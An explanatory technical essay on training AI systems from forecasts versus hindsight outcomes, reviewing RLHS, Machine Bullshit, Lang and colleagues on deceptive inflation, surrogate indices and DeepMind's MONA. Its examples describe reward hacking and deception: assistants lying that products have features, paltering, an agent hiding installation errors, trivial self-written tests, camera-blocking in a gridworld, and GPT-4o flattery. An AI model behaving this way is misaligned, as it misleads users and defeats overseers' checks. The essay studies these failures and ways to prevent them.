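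They argue that errors in the world model give the assistant no reason to mislead, because nothing it says can change them. The assistant can't change the errors, but it can still gain reward from them. If the world model puts the chance of 8K at 60% when it is really 30%, buying the television has a hindsight value of 0.2. An honest assistant would leave the shopper believing the chance is 30%, so she wouldn't buy and the assistant would get a reward of 0. It therefore does better by lying to get her to buy. With many products to choose from, it would learn to push the ones that the world model overrates, just as the literary scout submitted the manuscript that the reader overrated.

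The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues proved that when a rater compares two conversations after seeing N steps of the outcome, the part she hasn't seen can change the difference in utility by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 at N = 0, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. At γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps. The proof assumes that the rater correctly judges whatever she has seen, so it accounts for the part of the outcome she hasn't seen but not for how the assistant's words influence her judgment. The definitions also assume that the user's preferences stay fixed, so they leave out advice that changes what she wants.

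### Training on simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops in the marketplace. In each conversation, the customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see a table of the features, with some entries unspecified, while the customer had to ask the assistant about them.

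The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models from Meta. A larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations, producing 11,000 comparisons for each setting.

The utility measure was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one test case, the cheapest television known to have 8K cost $1,438, so a customer who paid $1,860 for another 8K model would score 0.77.

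With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. The table gives the final marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. PPO fits a reward model to the comparisons and uses it to train the assistant, while DPO trains the assistant on the comparisons directly. In these runs the customer got partial hindsight, which left out information about the products she hadn't chosen.

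| Training method and feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight from a small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, since no other result scores below zero. An assistant that persuaded every customer to buy nothing would have done much better. Yet a company that compared only the ratings would choose one of the two assistants with negative utility.

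In the last row, the assistant's own base model simulated the outcomes. Its predictions were less accurate, but utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This suggests that a mediocre world model can be good enough when the outcome is as simple as whether a television has 8K.

Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings, and hindsight feedback raised utility in both. The effects were smaller outside the training tasks. On a test of recognising made-up answers to questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback in the marketplace, and 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

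### A study with 200 people

To test whether real customers would react the same way, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. Half consulted a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half one trained on partial hindsight. Each participant had to find a product with a particular feature. They could ask about the feature, ask about the price, or decide, and they read answers the assistant had generated beforehand.

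Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is based on that last choice.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
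| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost identical, so they did not show which was better. Once buyers learned what they had bought, the average rating fell by more than a point for the assistant trained on immediate feedback but hardly changed for the other. The other assistant's first ratings also correlated with utility, while those of the assistant trained on immediate feedback showed no significant correlation.

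The differences in utility and regret are large, and Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained assistant did consistently better across scenarios. But there were only ten scenarios, and the people in each group read answers from the same prepared set. The small p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility, are therefore better evidence about these ten conversations than about shopping advice in general.

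### What partial hindsight misses

The training used no human feedback. Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against people in a separate study of ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but weak evidence, because it would happen about 6% of the time even if the true agreement rate were 75%. A majority vote also hides disagreement between individuals, who would each give their own ratings in ordinary training.

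The choices were short and scripted, and a single fact about the product determined whether the customer had done well. Career or medical advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and the result depends on many later decisions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases would need a more adaptive simulation. The world model would also be harder to check, because nobody would yet know the real outcomes.

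A failure case in the paper shows a problem that a better world model wouldn't solve. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 had them, while the listing for a third at $584 didn't include that information. An assistant trained on partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model was suitable, and she bought it. The purchase had a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. But she would learn only that the racks were adjustable, so her rating wouldn't reflect the $180 she could have saved.

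Partial hindsight therefore penalizes false claims about the chosen product more reliably than it penalizes silence about the others. Wrongly advising a customer to buy nothing is even harder to detect, because people who don't buy get no new information. Oracle hindsight, in which the simulated customer sees everything, produced good alignment in the experiments. For a real decision, it would require simulating every option the customer turned down. Even then, a system rewarded for good outcomes might achieve them by methods nobody would have approved in advance.

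### Later tests of the same models

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what the assistants had learned to say. They made three versions of each of the 1,200 marketplace test cases. The cheapest product had the requested feature in one version, lacked it in another, and came with no information about it in the third. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

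| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training on immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability it gave each answer to measure its beliefs. They concluded that training had left the model's knowledge largely intact but had weakened the connection between its beliefs and what it told customers. Giving the model more information about the products would therefore not correct its habit of ignoring that information.

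True statements can also mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk. This tactic is known as paltering. It was associated with a 0.49 drop in customer utility before training and a 0.89 drop afterwards. Unsupported claims did about as much harm after training as before. These figures depend on a language model's judgement of which answers were misleading, and human judges often disagreed with one another about that.

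Paltering increased by 57.8% in the marketplace but by only 7.9% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant. Liang and colleagues published *RLHS* in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

Rewarding immediate approval can cause problems in deployed systems too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model praised a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. This behavior may have had a simpler cause than a mistaken forecast, since people can enjoy flattery and reward it without expecting anything good to follow.

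### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can be wrong about the past as well as the future. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied an agent that can see everything it does but whose rater sees only a record, such as a log file. Different runs can produce the same log, so the rater has to judge how likely each run is.

Write G for the true return of a run and G_obs for the return that the rater expects after reading the log. If the engineers assume that she saw everything, they will fit their reward model to G_obs, and the agent will learn to maximise it. The overestimation error of a run is

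max(0, G_obs − G)

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher average G_obs. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

The main example is an agent that installs software. It can install graphics drivers, which adds 1 to the user's payoff, and then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. Success adds another 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which subtracts another 1 if the installation fails. If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failed CUDA installation.

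Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. She rates a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 and a log with a visible error at −4. The last two columns show the case where CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return | Rater's estimate | True return, second case | Rater's estimate, second case |
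|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the rater values hiding errors most highly, at 4.5, although its true value is 3. Hiding errors produces an average overestimation error of 1.5, compared with zero for honest logging, so it counts as deceptive inflation. The incentive disappears only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

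A rater's suspicion can also make the agent act worse. In the second case, the agent should stop after the drivers, but the rater would probably take its silence for a hidden failure. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail, just to leave a visible record. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that a policy reduces the rater's underestimation in a way that lowers the true return. They proved that if what happened fully determines the log, and training on such ratings produces a suboptimal policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

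A rater who estimates a 50% chance that a log showing no errors hides a failure may have been well calibrated for the logs she had seen until then. Once the agent learns to hide every error, nearly all such logs hide failures, and her estimate is too low. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons correctly from it. Rating logs during training could help her learn the policy, but only if she sometimes finds out what the logs hid.

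Engineers could instead tell the learning program what the rater can and can't see. In four tests with a simulated rater, this produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The method failed in the first case above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings can't show whether the user values the two kinds of success equally.

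Hindsight would solve part of this problem, because the user would discover that CUDA was missing as soon as a program needed it. She might still not learn that the agent had hidden the error.

### Short-term measures that predict long-term results

Companies that run websites face the same delay when they test a new feature. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) points out that digital experiments reveal changes in engagement well before changes in customer retention or revenue. Developers of a recommender system, which chooses what each user sees, may therefore judge a new version by how much people watch in the first week, even though the developers care whether those people still subscribe a year later.

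The simplest approach is to multiply the short-term effect on some measure by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers industry practice, calls this an autosurrogate. In 2019, Athey and co-authors proposed combining many short-term measures into a surrogate index:

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of short-term measures, and X is what the company knew about each user beforehand. Analysts fit μ to past users whose outcomes they know, then calculate μ for everyone in a new experiment. The predicted long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average μ.

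*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this method. The company must assign users to the two versions at random, or in a way that X fully accounts for. Among users with the same S and X, the outcome must not depend on which version they used, a condition called surrogacy. S and X must also predict Y in the experiment as they did in the past data.

Surrogacy is the hardest condition to meet. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) traces it to a 1989 paper by Prentice and shows that it holds if the new version affects the outcome only through the short-term measures and no unmeasured factor influences both the outcome and either those measures or which version people get. Random assignment ensures that nothing influences both which version people get and the outcome, but it can't rule out a hidden factor that affects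 both first-week viewing and whether people stay, such as how much they like the films on offer.

### How optimising the measure breaks the condition

Suppose 80% of people who watch a streaming service heavily in their first week still subscribe a year later, compared with 40% of light viewers. A new version plays the next video automatically, which raises the share of heavy viewers from 30% to 50%.

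| | Heavy viewers | Still subscribed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30% | 52% |
| New version, as the index predicts | 50% | 60% |
| New version, if autoplay adds only viewing time | 50% | 52% |
| New version, if it also annoys the extra heavy viewers | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, before autoplay, heavy viewers watched more and stayed because they liked the films. Autoplay makes another 20% of users watch more without making them like the films, so 40% of them stay, as before. The index predicts an 8-point gain in retention, but retention doesn't change. In the last row, autoplay irritates those users, and only 30% of them stay. Viewing rises while retention falls, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox.

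The index may have been correct for every change the company had made before. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) requires invariance, which means that the relationship between the short-term measures and the outcome must, on average, be the same in the experiment as in the historical data. A faster video player might meet this requirement, because people would watch more of what they already liked. But a system that searches thousands of possible changes for the highest index will choose whatever raises viewing most, whether or not it meets the requirement. Its choice may rely on methods that were rare or absent when analysts fitted the index.

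Adding more short-term measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because they capture more of the ways a change can affect the outcome. For example, the company could count how often people stop an autoplayed video within a minute. The index would then predict a lower outcome from unwanted viewing, and a system optimising the index would have to find another way to exploit it that the measures don't capture.

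In the study of 200 shoppers, customers' first ratings were not a valid surrogate for their utility. If they had been, customers who gave the same first rating would have had the same average utility whichever assistant they used. The two assistants had nearly equal first ratings, 3.74 and 3.69, but their customers' average utilities were −0.16 and 0.43 respectively, so a conversion from ratings to utility that was right for one assistant would have been wrong for the other.

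The company could work out a new conversion for each assistant, but it would first have to wait to see how that assistant's customers fared, and the ratings were supposed to make that wait unnecessary. Further training on the converted ratings could then make the new conversion wrong too.

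## Approval by an overseer in place of outcomes

In hindsight feedback, the rater waits for a result that can correct their forecast. In *MONA* (short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and kept later results out of the reward. They rewarded each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it would be later. The agent ignores rewards from later steps, so any foresight it gains from training has to come from the overseer.

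MONA addresses the concern that an agent trained on outcomes may find a long plan that scores well for reasons nobody understands. An overseer who can't tell whether the plan is brilliant or harmful can't penalise it. Under MONA, she doesn't approve of a step that makes no sense to her, so training gives the agent no reason to take it, even if she can't recognise the harm.

The idea comes from Paul Christiano, who described approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly if she thought about it at length. When playing chess, it makes the moves she considers good, even if a stronger player would see better ones. *MONA*, a blog post about the research by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, credits Christiano and contrasts two ways an agent can learn to allow for the future: from rewards that already include someone's forecast, or by adding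 up the rewards that follow each action. The MONA method uses only the first.

### What the agent maximises

An ordinary agent in state s chooses the action a with the highest average value of r(s, a) + γV(s′). A MONA agent instead maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice, engineers cut each run into one-step episodes and train on those.

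This reward deliberately mixes reward and value. In earlier examples, this mixing made agents linger because they counted the rewards from all their later moves. A one-step agent doesn't linger if the forecasts are correct. Suppose such an agent in the chain of squares earns the value of each square it enters, plus 1 for the goal. From s₃, entering the goal earns 1 and stepping back to s₂ earns 0.9, so the agent enters the goal. In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, a one-step agent would also leave the intermediate state, because the goal has a higher value.

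It also makes no difference whether the overseer reports the forecast itself or the change in it. The change is the forecast minus the value of the present state, which is the same for every action the agent could take there.

The overseer has to take delay into account. If she rates only the chance of eventual success, an agent with a 90% chance can waste a step and still have a 90% chance. It could ask an unnecessary question at every step without losing any approval.

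Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, the MONA agent also acts optimally. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent can improve on the expert's choices because at each step it takes the best action, assuming the expert will act from then on. Both results concern the reward in the original task, which may itself be a poor proxy.

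### Hacks that need more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, an agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, as when a chat model flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might first disable a sensor and then exploit the missing readings.

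They consider multi-step reward hacking more dangerous. A longer plan gives the agent more options, lets it interfere with later evaluations, and can take it into situations no person has seen. These are reasons to expect longer plans to be harder to judge, though an expert might still find a complete plan easier to judge than an isolated step.

Their Theorem 3.1 describes what an agent has a reason to control under each kind of training. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent counts.

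An ordinary agent's action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and each state affects a reward, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. A MONA agent counts only the immediate reward and the approval, so it has a control incentive over those two and the state its action directly affects, but not over any later state or reward.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. The theorem rules out only the incentive to prepare for rewards at later steps.

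In a podcast interview with Lindner, Filan (2025) raised a related objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an agent is writing a book and the overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If she imagines a bestseller and doesn't notice that it would be propaganda, she approves the first step of a harmful plan. She has then rewarded that step for the later steps she expects, even though the training doesn't pass rewards back from later steps to earlier ones.

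Farquhar and colleagues accept that each step of a multi-step hack might look best to people. An agent might also pursue such a hack without a reward for it, because of goals it acquired elsewhere.

### Tests that are too easy

The main experiment modelled a developer who relies on an agent to help measure the agent's own work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. The model then wrote a program, which the researchers scored by the share of those tests it passed. A second copy of the model graded the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but wasn't asked to check whether they covered the whole problem.

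The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score also counted as credit for writing the tests.

Suppose thorough tests get a grade of 0.95 and the model's program passes 80% of them, while ten trivial tests get 0.9 and the program passes them all. The test grade had a weight of 0.1 in the experiment. Leaving out minor penalties, the rewards are:

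| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | 0.8 | 0.895 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1 | 1.09 |

An ordinary agent compares the totals and writes trivial tests, while a MONA agent compares only the rewards for the tests. The MONA agent writes thorough tests because their reward is 0.005 higher and later rewards don't affect its choice.

The models behaved much as this example suggests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem with ten copies of the same test, which used a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. On the same problem, the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten random seeds, ordinary training produced higher scores on the models' own tests, but MONA produced programs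 that did better on separate tests the models never saw.

Filan asked why MONA didn't produce trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. The grading instructions gave full marks to any test that was valid and correct, so a grader who followed them exactly would have given ten copies of an easy test the top grade. Lindner replied that the grader probably also favoured thorough tests, and that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. If trivial and thorough tests got equal grades, a model trained with MONA would keep writing whichever kind it already tended to write.

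The overseer has to rate the first step of a hack at least slightly below honest work, but she doesn't have to recognise it as part of a hack. Lindner expects her to rate it lower fairly often, because preparations for a hack tend to look odd to someone judging progress on the task.

MONA did nothing to prevent a hack within the second step. The model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers removed the advantage of doing this by subtracting 0.002 from the reward for every character of code. They had to know about the hack to choose that penalty, so this part of the experiment relied on the ordinary method of detecting a hack and then fixing it.

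The researchers also made Gemini's starting performance artificially low. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for training to improve it, they told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution.

In a second two-step task, the model reviewed loan applications. Ordinary training led it to base its decisions on nationality, which it was supposed to ignore, but MONA did not. A further task, in which two agents bid in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce a stable hack for MONA to prevent.

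### Looking further ahead

The researchers varied how far ahead an agent planned in a gridworld of 16 squares. The agent pushes boxes into a hole, earning 1 for each box and losing 0.01 per move. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in.

If the intended plan takes 8 moves, it earns 0.92, and if the hack takes 20, it earns 1.80. An agent that maximizes total reward over the whole run therefore prefers the hack. The approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in one box and stops. A move towards blocking the camera is a detour from that policy, so it gets less approval than a move towards the hole.

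They then let the agent count its own rewards for M steps before relying on approval for the rest, roughly

r_I(step 1) + r_I(step 2) + … + r_I(step M) + r_A

With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera. In a variant where it needed up to three boxes to cover the camera, longer horizons remained safe because the hack took more steps to increase the reward. But a designer who hasn't discovered the hack doesn't know how many steps it takes and has to guess conservatively.

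The researchers also added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but the researchers could still find one that gave strong performance without hacking. With very noisy approval, the one-step agent hacked more than it did with no approval. Without approval, however, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

Another test started from a neural network that already hacked on every run. MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. This is better evidence about incentives than the other runs, because an agent that starts out honest might avoid a hack only because it never discovers it.

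A shorter horizon doesn't always reduce the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which a one-step agent happens to take the best route and gets 91, while a two-step agent takes the other route and gets −91. A short-sighted agent could similarly stumble into a long hack if the first step gets a high reward by itself. They think this is unlikely in realistic tasks, but the possibility prevents them from proving that MONA excludes any particular class of hacks.

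### Approval that depends on outcomes

An engineer might try to improve the approval by checking what happens after each action. For example, a frozen copy of the model could finish the task from that point, and the return it earns could serve as the approval. The agent in training would then have no reason to cooperate with its later self, whose actions never affect its reward.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in one of their two-step tasks, and multi-step reward hacking returned. The agent learned to take first steps that led the frozen model to complete the hack. In the causal diagram, this kind of approval adds a path from the action through later states to the reward, so Theorem 3.1 no longer applies.

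The researchers list six ways to produce approval, roughly in order from most to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | Excludes plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | She may misjudge it |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, advises her | It may foresee a profitable hack and favour the first step |
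| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality | The agent may steer her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The result is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The third shows that a more accurate forecast can make training less safe. Traders who bet on the agent's measured reward will bid up the price when they spot a hack that is likely to work. The overseer then approves the first step without knowing why the price rose. Her approval protects against the hack only if it reflects what she wants to happen and not just the reward she expects the agent to receive.

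### When a program learns to approve

In the gridworld, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy they knew to be correct. A real overseer would be less reliable. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) provides code to test what difference this makes, with five sources of approval: the exact values, the exact values with noise, a deliberately misspecified version, a learned classifier, and a learned classifier with calibrated probabilities.

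The learned versions use two simple classifiers. One predicts the probability that a move leads to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it leads to hacking. The approval is the first probability minus the second. Training the second classifier requires examples that someone has already identified as hacking, but MONA is supposed to work without such examples.

| Training | Runs with the hack | Runs with the intended behaviour |
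|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original research, so they don't independently replicate its training runs. Only the last row comes from a new run, in which the agent did neither the task nor the hack in about 88% of cases. Heath attributes this to insufficient training and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

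Heath's training runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. The best learned version trained for 1,536 steps, enough for only about 31 full-length attempts at the task. More training might produce a competent agent or bring the hack back, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether learned approval is safe.

### Reward that no later step takes back

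Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping, but MONA lacks the protection of potential-based shaping. Its agent optimizes only the reward for the current step, so it ignores the final subtraction that would cancel unearned reward.

If the forecast for a program rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the program then fails, the actions that raised the forecast keep all the credit for the increase. The designer could subtract 0.9 at the last step, but this wouldn't affect any choice because every action available at that step would lose the same amount.

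The two methods therefore fail in opposite situations:

| What the agent does | Shaping with the full return | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a failing program look promising | Loses later what it gained | Keeps the approval |
| Alters the tests early so that a failing program will pass | Keeps the reward for passing | Gains nothing from the alteration unless the overseer approves of it |

Lengthening MONA's horizon to include the final subtraction would remove the reward for looking promising, because the subtraction would count against the earlier steps that inflated the forecast. But the reward for passing the tests would then also count toward the earlier step at which the agent altered them, which would make long hacks worthwhile.

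The quality of the forecast therefore matters much more under MONA than under shaping. Suppose a MONA overseer estimates each action's value, assuming the best possible continuation, to within e. The action she rates highest can then be up to 2e worse than the best one, and over N steps the losses can total as much as 2eN. On a ten-step task, errors of 3 percentage points could reduce the chance of success by as much as 60 points.

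Chance errors will often do less damage than that. In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of them gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer isn't paying attention and approves a click on the menu link. At the next step she sees the menu and approves going back, so the agent loses two clicks. He would also let her see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many such mistakes. But if the agent has convinced her that the menu page is where customers book, she will make the same mistake at the next step.

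### Foresight or hindsight

Liang and colleagues recommend that evaluators judge an agent's actions in hindsight, because the agent can inflate their predictions of how those actions will turn out. Farquhar and colleagues recommend relying on such predictions, because an agent can corrupt the outcomes. Suppose an agent looks after a cold store for vaccines and can follow one of three plans.

| Plan | True value | Overseer's forecast at the first step | Score measured later |
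|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the cooling unit | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Adjust a dial and call it a full repair | −2 | 9 | −2 |
| Move the thermometer into the cold air, then cut the cooling to save power | −5 | 1 | 10 |

An agent rewarded for an overseer's forecast manipulates the forecast, while an agent rewarded for the later score tampers with how that score is measured. Each method gives a low reward to the plan that exploits the other.

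Both groups accept that an agent can inflate a forecast made before the outcome. Liang and colleagues treat this as the main problem and show that it left simulated and real customers worse off. Farquhar and colleagues class such deception as single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent. They propose countering it with better oversight, such as tools that help the overseer check an agent's claims.

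The next premise is that the outcome provides independent evidence. It did in the shopping experiments, because the assistant stopped acting before the simulated purchase and couldn't change whether a television had 8K. But an agent that keeps acting can change the later evidence, as the gridworld agent did when it blocked the camera. The hindsight results therefore don't show that outcomes remain reliable when an agent has many steps in which to interfere with them.

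Farquhar and colleagues cite their failed experiment with rolled-out approval as a concrete problem for hindsight. The experiment shows that feedback based on simulated outcomes can reward multi-step hacking. But the frozen model's final decision in that experiment could score well through the behaviour the designer wanted to avoid, whereas the customers rated whether a purchase had met their needs, which is closer to the true reward. The dishwasher customer is a closer parallel, because her rating couldn't reflect the money she might have saved.

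Farquhar and colleagues' case for foresight also assumes that people can judge a single action more reliably than a long plan. Whether they can depends on the size of the action and on what the overseer can check. In the coding task, one step could contain 4,096 tokens, enough for a long and persuasive argument. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. But a false claim about a television fits in one sentence, so shorter steps don't help an overseer who can't verify it.

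The last premise is that single-step hacks do less harm than multi-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues expect them to produce mostly useless behaviour, because one small action can't change much. This is plausible for an agent that clicks links, but less so for one that gives medical advice, because a single answer could persuade a patient to refuse treatment.

Neither group tested the other's method on its own tasks. On the evidence so far, hindsight suits an agent that gives advice but has no control over the result. Foresight suits an agent that could tamper with the result but whose individual steps a competent overseer can check. An agent that can both mislead the overseer and tamper with the result, such as one that reports on its own long-running work, can exploit either method.

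### What the agent gives up

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't maximise total reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have given it little approval, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

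In Go, giving up moves that the overseer doesn't understand would only hurt performance, since the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is a poor proxy, such a move may be brilliant, or it may lead to a situation where the reward no longer measures what people want. MONA gives up the brilliant moves to avoid the harmful ones. This was worthwhile in the coding task, where the agent with the lower measured reward wrote better programs.

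An agent can still do better than its overseer if good actions are easier to recognise than to invent. It may work faster, or explain a new plan well enough for the overseer to approve it. A reader of the blog post asked whether the overseer model could choose the actions itself. One of the authors replied that true reward rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks, even though the same model served as agent and overseer. He acknowledged that the evidence is weaker in the coding task, where the researchers had told only the agent to perform badly.

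In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of that time. They preferred better monitoring, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They proposed MONA for more capable agents, and for special cases in which even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. In those cases, training an agent against an imperfect monitor could teach it to avoid detection.

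## Detecting and preventing inflated expectations

When a reward depends on a forecast, a designer can find some faults before training by adding up the reward by hand. Other faults appear only once the designer can compare the forecasts with actual outcomes.

### Adding up the reward

A loop is any series of moves that brings the agent back to the state it started from, including a single step in which it stays put. To check one, the designer leaves out the true reward and adds up whatever the forecast contributes. Without discounting, a reward for changes in a forecast should total zero. With discounting, a correct shaping reward around a loop of n steps from state s should total

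(γⁿ − 1)Φ(s)

The size of a loop's net reward matters as well as its sign. In the chain of squares, the agent should lose 0.19 by going from s₃ to s₂ and back. If the code leaves out the discount factor, the agent loses only 0.01, and a designer who looked only for loops that gain reward would miss the fault.

Other rewards may not cancel around every loop, so the designer can compare each loop's proxy reward per step with that of the intended route. In the three-state example, this comparison gives the threshold of about 0.198.

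The code may treat an episode differently depending on whether it ends in success, in failure, at a time limit or because the agent quits. A designer can test this by setting the true reward to zero and replacing the forecaster with a table of random numbers. The shaping theorem doesn't need accurate forecasts, so all finished runs from the same start should have the same discounted total, −Φ(s₀). If runs that hit the time limit have a different total, the code isn't setting the terminal potential to zero there. A reward that deliberately keeps the last forecast will fail this test, so its designer has to check the forecasts directly.

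### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

For that check, the designer draws a random sample of the agent's current work, records each forecast that entered the reward, and waits. Suppose the forecasts for 200 cases average 0.8, but only 100 cases succeed, a rate of 0.5. The standard error of that rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035

The gap is 0.3, with a 95% interval from about 0.23 to 0.37. If the forecasts had been right, about 160 cases would have succeeded, with a standard deviation of at most 5.7. The actual count is more than ten standard deviations lower, so chance can't explain the gap.

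This calculation assumes the cases are independent. If they came from only ten projects, and each project succeeded or failed as a whole, the standard error would be 0.16 and the gap would be less than two standard errors.

The gap shows that the forecaster overrates the agent's present work. It doesn't prove reward hacking, because the agent's success rate may have risen from 0.3 to 0.5 during training while the forecasts rose faster. It also doesn't show whether the forecasts still rank the work correctly. Two audits with the same averages can have opposite implications:

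| | Success among 100 cases rated 0.65 | Success among 100 cases rated 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit A | 35% | 65% |
| Audit B | 65% | 35% |

In audit A, every forecast is 0.3 too high, so the excess cancels when the agent compares one attempt with another. In audit B, the work with the highest ratings fails most often, so more training on these forecasts would probably make the agent worse. With 200 cases, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to tell the audits apart.

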